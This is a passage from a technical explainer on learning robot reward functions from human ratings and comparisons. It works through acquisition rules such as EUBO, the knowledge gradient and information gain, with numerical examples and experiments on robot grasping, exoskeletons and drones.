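The gain $g_j$ is a running total of how well function $j$ has performed, and $\eta$ sets how strongly past performance counts. All gains start at zero, so every function is equally likely to be chosen first. In the version Daniel and colleagues describe, the system then adds the model's predicted score for the chosen function's nominated item to that function's gain and leaves the other gains unchanged.

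This can make the system favor one function far too early. Suppose the portfolio contains the three functions above, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the first draw selects probability of improvement. It nominates A, which is rated 7.2, as predicted. The system then has a 95% chance of following probability of improvement the next time, although it has not tried the other two. On a scale that runs to 1000, a single good score would all but fix the choice of function unless $\eta$ were very small.

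The gains are also the wrong measure for a system meant to learn, because they are based on the predicted scores of the items a function nominates. A question about C has a gain of 4.0 even if its answer would change the model far more than an answer about A would.

### Active reward learning

All four functions come from Bayesian optimisation. In the plain form of the method, a Gaussian process relates the robot's control settings directly to the score. The acquisition function selects settings, the robot tries them, and the rater scores the result, so every trial requires a rating.

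Daniel and colleagues split this into two problems. The reward model, a Gaussian process, relates outcomes to ratings, and a separate learning algorithm finds control settings that produce good outcomes. Outcomes usually have far fewer dimensions than control settings, so the Gaussian process has a smaller space to cover. The robot can also practise many times for each question.

The learning algorithm was *relative entropy policy search*. It weights each rollout in a batch in proportion to $e^{\hat R/\eta}$, where $\hat R$ is the reward model's prediction (this $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in GP-Hedge), then fits the new policy to the weighted rollouts. If three rollouts have predicted rewards of 900, 800 and 700 and $\eta$ is 100, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The algorithm chooses $\eta$ so that the new policy stays within a set distance of the old one. This also keeps the policy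 near outcomes that the rater has scored, where the reward model is reliable.

Because of the split, the system can ask only about outcomes that the robot has already produced, whereas plain Bayesian optimisation can ask about any setting. A robot hand can't be told to produce a particular set of fingertip forces, because the joint positions that lead to them are unknown and some combinations of forces may be physically impossible. Learning how settings lead to outcomes would solve this, but Daniel and colleagues expected it to take many more rollouts than learning the task itself.

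The acquisition function therefore chooses from a list of past outcomes. This simplifies the calculation, because the system can compute the function for every entry instead of searching a continuous space with many local peaks. But exploration now depends on the policy.

"Improvement" also means something different in active reward learning. In plain Bayesian optimisation, asking about an item is the only way to try it, but in active reward learning the robot has already tried every item on the list, and a rating only corrects the reward model's estimate of it. The correction is useful if it changes the weights in the next policy update. None of the four functions measures this, so the 2015 paper adds a fifth that estimates how much a rating would change the policy.

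### Reaching with a simulated arm

To compare the functions over many repetitions, Daniel and colleagues used a simulated five-link arm that moves in a plane. Twenty parameters described the motion of each joint, so the policy had 100 parameters. The arm had to reach a target, and its true reward was 1000 minus 100 times the distance between its tip and the target. The reward model received only the five joint angles, so it had to learn how they determine that distance.

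A simulated rater returned the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to misjudging the distance by 0.2 units. In a separate check, a person gave the scores by setting a vertical bar on a screen, and the arm learned in much the same way.

The four acquisition functions led to similar final rewards but required different numbers of queries. Upper confidence bound required the most. Probability of improvement required the fewest and ended with a slightly lower reward than the others. Daniel and colleagues chose it for the real robot because human time was the scarcer resource.

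These counts depend on the stopping rule as well as the acquisition function. The system considered only rollouts from the latest batch and those already rated, and it stopped requesting ratings for the round when the function selected an outcome that already had one. A greedy function soon reselects a highly rated outcome, which ends the round's requests, whereas a function with a large bonus for uncertainty keeps selecting unrated outcomes. Probability of improvement probably used so few ratings partly because it is greedy and so triggered the stopping rule early.

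Active reward learning was also compared on the same task with plain Bayesian optimisation, which had to learn how 100 parameters determine the score. Both methods used probability of improvement. After 50 queries, plain Bayesian optimisation had not reached a good solution, and active reward learning was significantly better.

This comparison is based on the number of ratings and leaves out robot time. Bayesian optimisation performed one rollout for each of its 50 ratings, while active reward learning could run many unrated rollouts between questions. If rollouts were harder to obtain than ratings, active reward learning's advantage would shrink. A hundred parameters was also a hard test for Bayesian optimisation as it stood in 2014. Stenger and colleagues report that newer versions, whose starting assumption is that the score changes slowly with the settings, do well on simulated problems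 of that size. On real hardware, the great majority of applications still tune fewer than ten parameters.

Daniel and colleagues also compared ratings with demonstrations on a simpler simulated task, in which the arm had to pass through one or two given points. They learned from the demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of the desired movement. The examples passed close to the points without hitting them exactly. With one point, five ratings led to a reward of 995 and five demonstrations to 983. With two points, five ratings did worse than demonstrations (970 against 994), but ten ratings did slightly better (998 against 996). Ratings were therefore competitive on a task that could be demonstrated, and many robot tasks are hard to demonstrate.

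### The grasping trials

The robot-hand experiment used the same method. The policy controlled 15 finger joints, and the hand had no camera or information about where it touched the box. The box measured 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres. With two metal bars inside, its contents weighed 350 grams, so a weak grip would drop it.

Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of 150 grasps each. The hand learned to grasp the box in all three, and the trials needed 6, 12 and 27 ratings.

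The third trial needed more questions because a joint in the thumb failed after about 80 grasps. Performance dropped because the hand could no longer produce the grasps that had earned high scores. It began to try others, whose fingertip forces were unlike any the rater had scored. The Gaussian process's predictions for these grasps were uncertain, so the system asked a burst of new questions, and the hand learned a grasp that did not depend on the broken joint. Nobody had programmed a response to hardware failure. The system adapted because it asked for ratings where the model was uncertain, and a fixed schedule of questions would not have adapted in this way.

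There was no correct reward to measure against, so the researchers sorted the grasps into three classes after the experiment. A grasp was a failure if the box stayed down or slipped when nudged, mediocre if it was stable but the box had turned, and a success if it was stable and the box kept its orientation. They also wrote a reward by hand that targeted a certain total force at the fingertips. With this reward, the hand learned to pick up the box reliably in two of three trials, and in the third it succeeded in ten of its last 15 grasps. But it did not keep the box in its original orientation, which the hand had learned to do from human scores. Orientation was not among the reward model's features, so the pattern of forces must have carried enough information about it. The researchers call their handwritten reward naive, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

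They then gave the hand a wooden pestle, 18 centimetres long and thicker at one end. The reward model started with the six ratings from the first box trial, and the system could not request more. In the single trial they ran, the hand learned to grasp the pestle reliably. The pestle required different joint positions from the box, but the fingertip forces of a good grasp were similar, and the reward model's only inputs were forces. A model that related joint positions directly to scores could have reused much less of what it learned from the box.

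Daniel and colleagues did all the human rating in these experiments themselves. They knew which features the model used and how it would use their scores, and they had good reason to be patient and consistent. They left testing how well other people could teach the robot to future work. They also compared the acquisition functions only in simulation, so the trials show that probability of improvement can work with a human rater but not that it works better than the alternatives.

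### Later comparisons of the functions

Later research has not shown which acquisition function is best. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation on physical machines and call the evidence inconclusive. In one earlier benchmark on ten simulated controllers, expected improvement did about as well as *max-value entropy search*, which picks the query expected to reveal most about the highest achievable value. Upper confidence bound did slightly worse. Robotics research almost never uses portfolios such as GP-Hedge, and the review mentions the 2014 experiments as an exception in which the portfolio did not improve results.

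The review includes its own small test, in which each method had 40 attempts to tune four settings of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Over 20 repetitions, the median score (lower is better) was 4,310 for logEI, 4,321 for max-value entropy search and 4,357 for upper confidence bound. The differences were not statistically significant.

These benchmarks give every method the same number of evaluations and compare only the quality of the results. They therefore don't measure how many ratings each method needs, which is what varied most in the reaching task. When the system can also choose not to ask for a rating, two acquisition functions can produce equally good policies while using very different numbers of ratings.

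Stenger and colleagues recommend starting with max-value entropy search for noisy problems with few dimensions, and with logEI for problems with many dimensions and little noise. Human ratings of a handful of features fit the first description better. Max-value entropy search also has no margin or multiplier to set, which helps when there are only a few ratings for tuning such settings. However, the recommendation rests mostly on experience with measured quantities rather than tests with human raters.

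### Human scores in recent work

Numerical scores from people remain uncommon in this field. Stenger and colleagues cite four hardware experiments that, by their account, fed such scores into standard Bayesian optimisation, but at least one of the four used rankings instead. In Deneault, Kim and colleagues' *Preferential Bayesian optimization improves the efficiency of printing objects with subjective qualities* (2025), a member of the research team ranked photographs of 3D-printed vases and cones, three at a time, and the algorithm turned each ranking into comparisons. Preferential Bayesian optimisation, the comparison-based method, also appears in the title of a second paper, Tran, Yamawaki and Yashima's *Mixed reality-enhanced spatial admittance control for human-robot collaboration using preferential Bayesian optimization* (2025).

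The other two are older. In *Data-efficient human training of a care motion controller*, Matsubara, Funaki and colleagues (2016) applied the approach to a robot that helps move patients. Comfort suits human scoring because the patient feels it directly.

In the remaining experiment, people rated omelettes. Junge, Thuruthel and colleagues built a robot that cooks them with ordinary kitchen tools, and in *Improving robotic cooking using batch bayesian optimization* (2020) they tried two ways of collecting the scores. In the sequential version, a person tasted and scored one omelette, and the algorithm used the score to choose the next recipe. In the batch version, the robot cooked a set of omelettes and the algorithm used all the scores together.

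In New Atlas' *Robot chef uses machine learning to perfect its omelette-making skills*, Fumiya Iida, who led the research, said the batches let tasters compare omelettes, because people usually judge taste in relative terms. The University of Cambridge's *A good egg* reports measurable improvements in the food. However, the acquisition function has to choose every recipe in a batch before the taster has scored any of them.

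## Choosing which two options to compare

Probability of improvement and expected improvement both measure a candidate against the best score so far, but a system that learns from comparisons has no such score. A taster who says which of two omelettes is better, for example, doesn't score either one. The system can use the highest predicted value instead, which is only an estimate. An option that wins many comparisons is probably better than its opponents, but they may all have been poor.

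The system also has to choose two options at once. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and for a machine with five adjustable settings each query is a list of ten numbers. Scoring the options separately and taking the top two is a poor shortcut, because the top two are often nearly identical. An answer is informative only if the system is unsure about the difference between the two hidden values. The variance of that difference is

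$$s^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2c_{ij},$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations for options $i$ and $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is their covariance. Suppose both standard deviations are 1.5. If the options are unrelated, $s^2$ is 4.5. If they are similar enough to have a correlation of 0.9, $s^2$ is only 0.45, and the system already knows roughly how they compare even though it is unsure how good either one is.

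Comparisons also make the mathematics harder. The model's beliefs stay Gaussian after a rating with normally distributed noise, but not after a comparison. If $i$ beats $j$, it becomes very unlikely that $j$ is much better, but $i$ may still be better by any margin, so the bell curve loses most of one side. Chu and Ghahramani dealt with this by finding the most probable hidden values and fitting a Gaussian around them, as many systems still do. The width of that Gaussian depends on which option won, so the system can no longer know in advance how much an answer will reduce its uncertainty and has to calculate the reduction for each possible answer.

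### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* is the search for the best option by means of comparisons. It usually works as follows:

1. The system asks for some comparisons between randomly chosen options, often four for each adjustable setting.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the answers.
3. An acquisition function scores possible pairs, and the system searches for the pair with the highest score.
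4. The rater sees both options and picks one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the query budget runs out.
6. The system recommends the option with the highest predicted value, which may be one that the rater has never seen.

In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), González, Dai and colleagues described the task as a sequence of duels and looked for the option with the best average chance of beating a random opponent. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues point out in *qEUBO* (2023) that computing this average over every possible opponent becomes impractical even with a moderate number of settings. Most later rules work with the hidden values directly.

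### Expected utility of the best option

The *expected utility of the best option* (EUBO) is the average value of whichever option in the pair is better:

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{r_i,r_j\}\big]=\mu_j+\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)+s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right),\qquad \Delta=\mu_i-\mu_j.$$

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues introduced the rule in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022), and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes it as widely used.

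Suppose a model fitted to comparisons treats the hidden values of options A, B and C as independent and makes the same predictions as in the earlier example: 7.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, 6.5 with 1.5, and 4.0 with 3.0. With comparisons, only the gaps between the values matter. EUBO is 7.52 for A and B, 7.42 for A and C, and 6.94 for B and C, so the system asks about A and B.

When the rater never makes a mistake and only one question is left, EUBO measures how much the system would learn from the answer, although it looks like a measure only of how good the options are. After the answer, the system can recommend the option the rater chose, and the expected value of that recommendation is exactly EUBO.

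EUBO undervalues a question when the system can sometimes do better by recommending a third option. This happens with B and C. If B wins, the system should still recommend A, and if C wins, it should recommend C. The expected value of the recommendation is therefore 7.28, above the EUBO of 6.94. But since the system will end up recommending either A or C, it can ask about those two instead, and that question has an EUBO of 7.42. The same argument works for any pair whose EUBO is too low, because a question about the two options the system might recommend is at least as good. The pair with the highest EUBO is therefore always a best final question.

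Real raters make mistakes. Lin and colleagues prove that, if these mistakes follow the probit model, the question EUBO picks is worth at most about $0.43\,\sigma_n$ less than the best question would be worth if the rater made none.

Lin and colleagues designed the rule for experiments that take a long time and produce several results, such as tests of a new recommender system on a website's users. An expert compares the results, and the system learns which trade-offs the expert prefers. The questions can be about hypothetical results, so the expert doesn't have to wait for the next experiment. But many combinations of results can't occur in practice, and questions about them waste the expert's time. Lin's team therefore used a second Gaussian process to predict which results were achievable and drew the questions from those.

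In their simulations, EUBO with this restriction did at least as well as random selection and selection for information gain on every test problem. Information gain with the same restriction did nearly as well. EUBO without the restriction wasted questions on impossible results.

The simulated rater picked the worse option 10% of the time, a rate based on pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta. Participants in those studies took an average of 8 to 13 seconds per comparison, so Lin and colleagues allowed about 15 minutes for 75 comparisons. Asking all 75 in one session gave about the same final result as spreading them over three, which matters when the expert's time is hard to schedule.

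### Comparing more than two options

Astudillo and colleagues extended the rule to queries in which the rater picks the best of $q$ options:

$$\mathrm{qEUBO}(1,\dots,q)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{r_1,\dots,r_q\}\big].$$

The expected highest value has no simple formula when there are more than two options, so the system estimates it by drawing many sets of values from the model and averaging the highest value in each. Kobalczyk and colleagues use qEUBO to reduce calls to the language model that turns written feedback into comparisons. qEUBO selects a few promising outcomes, and the language model judges pairs of them.

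The main competitor was a version of expected improvement for several options. It calculates how far the best option in the query is expected to exceed a benchmark, which is the highest predicted value among the options already compared. In the example, the benchmark is A's 7.2. The expected improvement is 0.50 for the pair B and C, 0.40 for A and B, and 0.32 for A and C, so this rule chooses B and C.

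Leaving A out would make sense with ratings, where scoring it again would reveal little, but it is a mistake with comparisons, because the direct way to learn whether B or C is better than A is to compare them with A. Astudillo and colleagues construct a case in which expected improvement never finds the best option, however many questions people answer. The flaw matters most when people already have a good, well-understood solution and want to improve on it.

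They tested both rules on six problems with four to seven settings, including the design of a car cab and people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. In each run, the rule selected 150 queries. With two options per query, qEUBO did best on every problem except the car cab. Expected improvement was usually second. It did about as well as qEUBO early on, then tended to stop improving.

Queries with four options reached a given regret in fewer answers than queries with two. Going from four options to six helped less, and less consistently. These comparisons leave out the time a rater needs to look at the extra options. Computing time was less of a concern because qEUBO took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each query, and the system can prepare the next one while the rater is thinking.

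### The exact knowledge gradient

EUBO picks the best final question only for a rater who makes no mistakes. The *knowledge gradient* allows for mistakes. It is the expected value of the option that the system would recommend after hearing the answer:

$$\mathrm{KG}(i,j)=P(i\succ j)\,\max_k\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid i\succ j]+P(j\succ i)\,\max_k\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid j\succ i].$$

The full definition also subtracts the value of the current recommendation, but this is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pair is chosen. The revised estimate for option $k$ if $i$ wins, $\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid i\succ j]$, is difficult to calculate because beliefs after a comparison aren't Gaussian. Researchers had thought an exact calculation intractable and used approximations such as EUBO, but Wu and Gardner (2026) found a simple formula for it in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*.

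Under the probit model, the rater picks $i$ when the perceived difference $r_i-r_j+\varepsilon$ is positive, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance $2\sigma_n^2$. Before the answer, this perceived difference and the value of any option $k$ are jointly normal. Learning that one of two jointly normal quantities is positive gives the other an *extended skew-normal* distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose average was already known to statisticians. The revised estimate is

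$$\mathbb{E}[r_k\mid i\succ j]=\mu_k+\frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,\,r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma_n^2}},\qquad \tau=\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma_n^2}}.$$

The fraction $\phi(\tau)/\Phi(\tau)$ is larger when the result is more surprising. The covariance determines which estimates change and in which direction. If option $k$ resembles the winner more than the loser, its estimate goes up.

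Suppose the noise variance $2\sigma_n^2$ is 1, so the rater picks the better of two options 84% of the time when they are one point apart. When A and B are compared, A has a 65% chance of winning, and a win would raise its estimate only slightly, to 7.23. A win for B would raise B's estimate from 6.5 to 7.80 and make it the new recommendation. The knowledge gradient for this pair is 7.43, the average of 7.23 and 7.80 weighted by their probabilities. It is 7.39 for A and C and 7.23 for B and C. The pairs rank in the same order as under EUBO, and noise has reduced the value of the best question by 0.09, well within the guaranteed limit of 0.30.

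If $\sigma_n$ is zero, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest knowledge gradient. With noise, the two rules can disagree.

Wu and Gardner compared the knowledge gradient with EUBO, logEI and random selection on six functions with two to seven settings. Each method had 100 queries after the random start. They tuned the noise so that simulated raters made mistakes in 10% of comparisons among the top 1% of options, then repeated the tests with a 30% error rate. The knowledge gradient was best on all but one function at the 10% rate, and it still did better than nearly all the other methods at 30%.

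Surprisingly, logEI did about as well as EUBO and nearly as well as the knowledge gradient, even though its formula doesn't account for comparisons. Astudillo and colleagues had found that ordinary expected improvement did well at first and then stalled, but runs of 100 queries may have been too short to show this. Wu and Gardner also used a much wider search range for one of the functions.

They also report a case in which EUBO did better, using a function with two settings and a simulated rater who made no mistakes. After 50 queries, the regret was 0.0182 for EUBO and 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. The difference is tiny, but the two rules chose very different pairs. EUBO chose nearly identical options close to the estimated best. The knowledge gradient chose options on either side of the estimated best, because its formula still assumed a noise variance of 1. This overestimate of the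 noise made it too cautious, since it treated close comparisons as unreliable.

With human raters, the opposite error may be more common, because people often can't tell nearly identical options apart and would then guess on EUBO's close pairs. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) lets raters answer that they notice no difference, and its acquisition function accounts for the chance of that answer.

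The knowledge gradient can also fail when raters are very noisy, because it accounts for the effect of only one more answer. If the noise variance in the example were 9, no single answer could change the recommendation from A. All three questions would tie with a knowledge gradient of 7.2, even though several answers together might well change the recommendation.

### Maximum uncertainty about the answer

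A system can also ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict, as long as the doubt is model uncertainty and not rating noise. Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, measure the model uncertainty about an answer as

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right)\right],$$

the variance of the win probability itself. Earlier work had estimated it by random sampling, and they derived an exact formula.

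The table shows this quantity for the three pairs, again with a noise variance of 1. The last two columns add up to the total variance of the answer, and bold marks the highest value in each column.

| Pair | Predicted winner | Variance of the difference in value | Total variance of the answer | From rating noise | From model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 65% | 2.34 | **0.23** | **0.12** | 0.11 |
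| A and C | A, 84% | 9.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| B and C | B, 76% | **11.25** | 0.18 | 0.05 | **0.13** |

If we choose the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50, we compare A and B, but about half of the uncertainty about that comparison is rating noise. B and C have both the highest variance of the difference and the most model uncertainty about the answer, so we would compare them under either of those criteria.

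Comparing B and C is a good way to learn about the options in general. If C wins, its estimate rises from 4.0 to 7.35, and if it loses, the estimate falls to 2.96. Either answer is very useful for a reward model that will later judge items like C. The comparison is nearly useless for someone who only wants the best of the three, because A remains the recommendation if B wins, and C barely overtakes A if C wins. Comparing A and B is better for that purpose, but it gives the system no information about C.

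Fauvel and Chalk combine the two aims in a rule called the *maximally uncertain challenge*. The first option, the champion, has the highest predicted value. The second, the challenger, is the option for which the model uncertainty about the answer is highest. In the example, the champion is A and the challenger is B, which has a model uncertainty of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for C. If the system used the variance of the difference instead, it would pick C, whose value is less certain. But A will probably beat C, so the answer is easier to predict. On a collection of 34 test functions, their proposed rules outperformed the earlier heuristics they tried.

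### Rules from duelling bandits

The rules above optimize only the quality of the final recommendation. In some applications, the options shown in each comparison matter too. A search engine that compares two ways of ranking results shows those results to real users, so a bad pair gives them poor results even if the answer is informative. Researchers call this problem a *duelling bandit*, and they sum its regret over every comparison.

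Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, proposed a rule that chooses by informed chance. *Thompson sampling* draws one possible version of the truth from the model and acts as if it were correct. Double Thompson sampling does this twice for each query:

1. For every pair of options, it draws a win probability from a distribution based on past results, $\theta_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(w_{ij}+1,\,w_{ji}+1)$, where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$.
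2. The first option is the one that beats the most others in this draw. Options that are unlikely to be the overall winner are left out.
3. It draws a fresh set of probabilities against the first option. The second option is the one with the highest chance of beating it, leaving out any that the system is already confident would win.

If B has won three of ten comparisons with A, a draw from the posterior makes B the favourite 11% of the time. If B has won 30 of 100, this almost never happens. Exploration therefore fades as comparisons accumulate, without a preset schedule.

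The method learns each pair separately and doesn't assume that options have hidden values, so it can handle a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It then looks for the option that beats the most others. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that the original version explores every potential winner when several are tied, which adds to its regret, and that an enhanced version breaks ties more carefully. With many options, there are too many pairs to learn one by one.

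A Gaussian process solves this by sharing information between similar options. The system draws two complete sets of hidden values and takes the best option from each, redrawing if the two options are the same. In the example, it would ask about A and B around 60% of the time, A and C 26%, and B and C 13%. Astudillo and colleagues found this version weaker than qEUBO and expected improvement, although they judged the methods only by their final recommendations. Researchers have also used double Thompson sampling to choose between responses from language models.

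MaxMinLCB, which Barna Pásztor, Parnian Kassraie and Andreas Krause proposed in 2024, replaces the random draws with a cautious calculation. For each option $i$, the system finds the opponent $j$ against which $i$ does worst on a pessimistic estimate. It then picks the $i$ whose worst case is best. In terms of hidden values, the rule is

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,\min_j\,\big(\mu_i-\mu_j-m\,s_{ij}\big),$$

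where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference and $m$ is a multiplier like the one in the upper confidence bound. The opponent is the $j$ that gives the minimum for $i^*$. The original version applies the bound to win probabilities and considers only options that could still be the best.

In the example, the first option is A, and its opponent is B if $m$ is below 1.68 and C if $m$ is above that. A larger multiplier therefore leads the system to compare A with less familiar options, but A stays in the comparison, unlike under the rule that picks B and C. Pásztor and colleagues also proved a regret bound. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) builds on their method of treating a pair as a single input to the Gaussian process, which lets the system use each answer to update its estimates for similar pairs too.

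### Searching in many dimensions

Most of these tests involve seven settings or fewer. A walking robot's policy can easily have dozens, and searching the whole space is then slow and needs too many answers. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) made problems with six settings manageable by searching along one line through the space at a time.

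Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, went much further by searching near good options instead of everywhere. They adapted three methods:

- **TuRPBO** searches inside a box around the best option so far, using Thompson sampling or qEUBO. The box grows after several wins in a row and shrinks after several losses.
- **GIPBO** asks about nearby options that should best reveal which way is uphill, then takes a step in that direction.
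- **PrefSQP** compares the current option with random neighbours, estimates both the slope and the curvature of the reward model, and uses them to decide where to go next.

Tests of the three methods used simulated raters and a budget of ten queries per setting. On functions with up to 96 settings, local search helped most when there were many settings and the value changed steeply. On smooth functions, rules that search everywhere did as well or better, because local methods could get stuck near a poor starting point. TuRPBO was the most reliable of the three because its box is initially wide enough to escape a poor starting point.

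The researchers also tuned the policies of two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 settings. TuRPBO found the best policies for both. The local methods also tried fewer bad policies, which would mean fewer falls on a real robot. But every run began with the best of a set of random policies, with five times as many policies in the set as the robot had settings. Without this starting point, the local methods were less reliable.

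Computing time ruled out some methods. GIPBO refits the model for both possible answers to every question it considers. On a function with 32 settings, it took 15,556 seconds (more than four hours), while a variant that picks neighbours at random took 12 seconds. With 64 settings, TuRPBO and PrefSQP each took about 50 minutes, and qEUBO took 82 minutes.

The larger obstacle is the time human raters would need. At ten queries per setting, the second walking robot requires 1,020 comparisons, which would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Menn and colleagues tested only simulated raters, and human raters may also be less consistent.

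### Trials that fail outright

When a drone crashes in the middle of a flip, a system that learns only from preferences records just that one trial lost to another, so it may go on to try similar settings. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduces CrashPBO, which lets raters report a crash as well as a preference. It then adds comparisons in which the crashed trial loses to every trial that didn't crash. With twelve successful trials and three crashes, this gives 36 extra comparisons without asking the rater any more questions. Raters can also report a "crash" for a trial that worked but that they strongly disliked.

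The researchers tried this with EUBO on simulated problems in which about half of all settings led to a crash. They also varied what the system compared each new trial with. The table shows the share of trials that crashed.

| Comparison | EUBO alone | With crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| New trial against the best so far | 30% | 11% |
| New trial against the previous one | 34% | 17% |
| Two new trials | 18% | 12% |

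The reduction in the first row is the 63% that the paper's abstract reports. The reduction is much smaller with two new trials, where EUBO alone already crashed less often. The quality of the final settings hardly changed. The averages rose by 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale where higher is better, and the standard deviations were above 0.1. Comparing each trial with the best so far gave the highest quality and needs only one new trial per answer.

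Three lab members then each used the system to tune a quadcopter's backflip. All three started from the same settings, but after 15 trials one had a small flip, another a round one and the third a fast one. Each had two or three crashes. The median trial took 75 seconds when the quadcopter crashed and 25 when it didn't, so avoiding crashes saves time as well as equipment.

In a test where a pendulum had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 swing-ups failed with CrashPBO, which uses crash reports, compared with 8 with EUBO alone and 9 with random selection. With an added weight, the figures were 6, 8 and 12. These are single runs, and luck played some part. One starting setting failed in the CrashPBO run but worked in the EUBO run. A chance failure like this does more harm when crash reports are used, because the system records it as a loss to every successful trial.

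### Trials with human subjects

Several studies have used comparisons to adjust exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear to help them move. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), Maegan Tucker, Ellen Novoseller and colleagues adjusted the step length of Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton, using 15 lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each participant walked 20 times, said which gait felt better, and could also ask for a longer or shorter step, by a little or a lot.

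Afterwards, the participants tried three step lengths in random order and ranked them without being told which was which. Every participant's ranking matched the order the system had learned. Three gaits can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would have a one in six chance of matching. The experiment shows that 20 trials can be enough to learn a person's preference about one setting. But the requests for longer or shorter steps also guided the search, so we can't tell how much the choice of questions contributed.

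Tucker and colleagues later extended the method to more settings and also tested it with people. They found a link between the gaits people preferred and objective measures of how dynamic the walking was, but individuals differed in what they valued.

Each answer can take considerable effort. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), five people walked on a treadmill with a hip exoskeleton and chose between two settings over 20 rounds. They rested for five minutes after every 15 minutes of walking so that fatigue would not affect their choices. The researchers also measured energy use, heart rate and muscle activity, which can show whether the preferred settings make walking physically easier.

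*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) covers preferences that may change with conditions. Six people tested an ankle exoskeleton and six tested an elbow exoskeleton, including three who tested both. In the elbow study, people lifted different loads at different levels of fatigue, because the best assistance may depend on both. In the ankle study, people walked with each setting until they felt ready to judge it.

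Judging pictures takes much less effort. Astudillo and colleagues collected 100 comparisons in which people picked which of two computer animations looked more like fire. A model fitted to these answers produced a realistic flame. The pairs were random, however. The model then served as the simulated rater in the tests of qEUBO, so no person answered a question that qEUBO had chosen.

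## Learning the whole reward function or only what the decision needs

In the earlier example, comparing options B and C was the best way to learn about the options in general, but it hardly helped identify the best one. The same conflict arises when a robot learns a reward function to choose its behaviour. The questions can cover the whole function or only the parts that affect what the robot does.

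Like the slider study, much robotics research assumes a path's reward is a weighted sum of features. The system starts with many candidate sets of weights, and each answer makes some more likely and others less likely.

### Volume removal

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017 to ask the question that should rule out the most candidates. This rule is called *volume removal*. If a rater with weights $w$ gives answer $q$ to query $Q$ with probability $P(q\mid Q,w)$, the score of a query is

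$$\mathrm{VR}(Q)=1-\sum_q\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The volume removal score depends only on the average prediction. With two options, it is highest when that average is 50%. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that a question with two identical options therefore gets the highest possible score. The rater can only guess, and the answer teaches the robot nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the computer's search for the highest-scoring question is imperfect and ends up choosing other questions.

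A question can also be useless when its two options differ. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. With volume removal, the robot asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but people can't see the difference between the two speeds.

### Information gain

Information gain, the expected reduction in model uncertainty, corrects this by subtracting the rater's own uncertainty:

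$$\mathrm{IG}(Q)=H\Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_w\Big[H\big(P(q\mid Q,w)\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is rating noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the rater's weights.

The table applies both rules to four questions about options A and B.

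| Predicted chance that the rater picks A | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% under every candidate | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 90% under every candidate | 0.18 | 0 bits |
| 90% under half the candidates, 10% under the rest | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 99% under half the candidates, 1% under the rest | 0.50 | 0.92 bits |

If every candidate predicts 50%, the system learns nothing from the answer, because either answer fits all the candidates equally well. In the third row, the system is just as unsure what the answer will be, but the answer shows which half of the candidates is probably right. It yields 0.53 bits rather than 1 because, whichever half is right, the rater picks the less likely option 10% of the time.

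Information gain also tends to favor questions that people find easy, although its formula doesn't include effort. A question scores well when the candidate reward functions confidently predict different answers, so the rater has a clear preference whichever candidate is right.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

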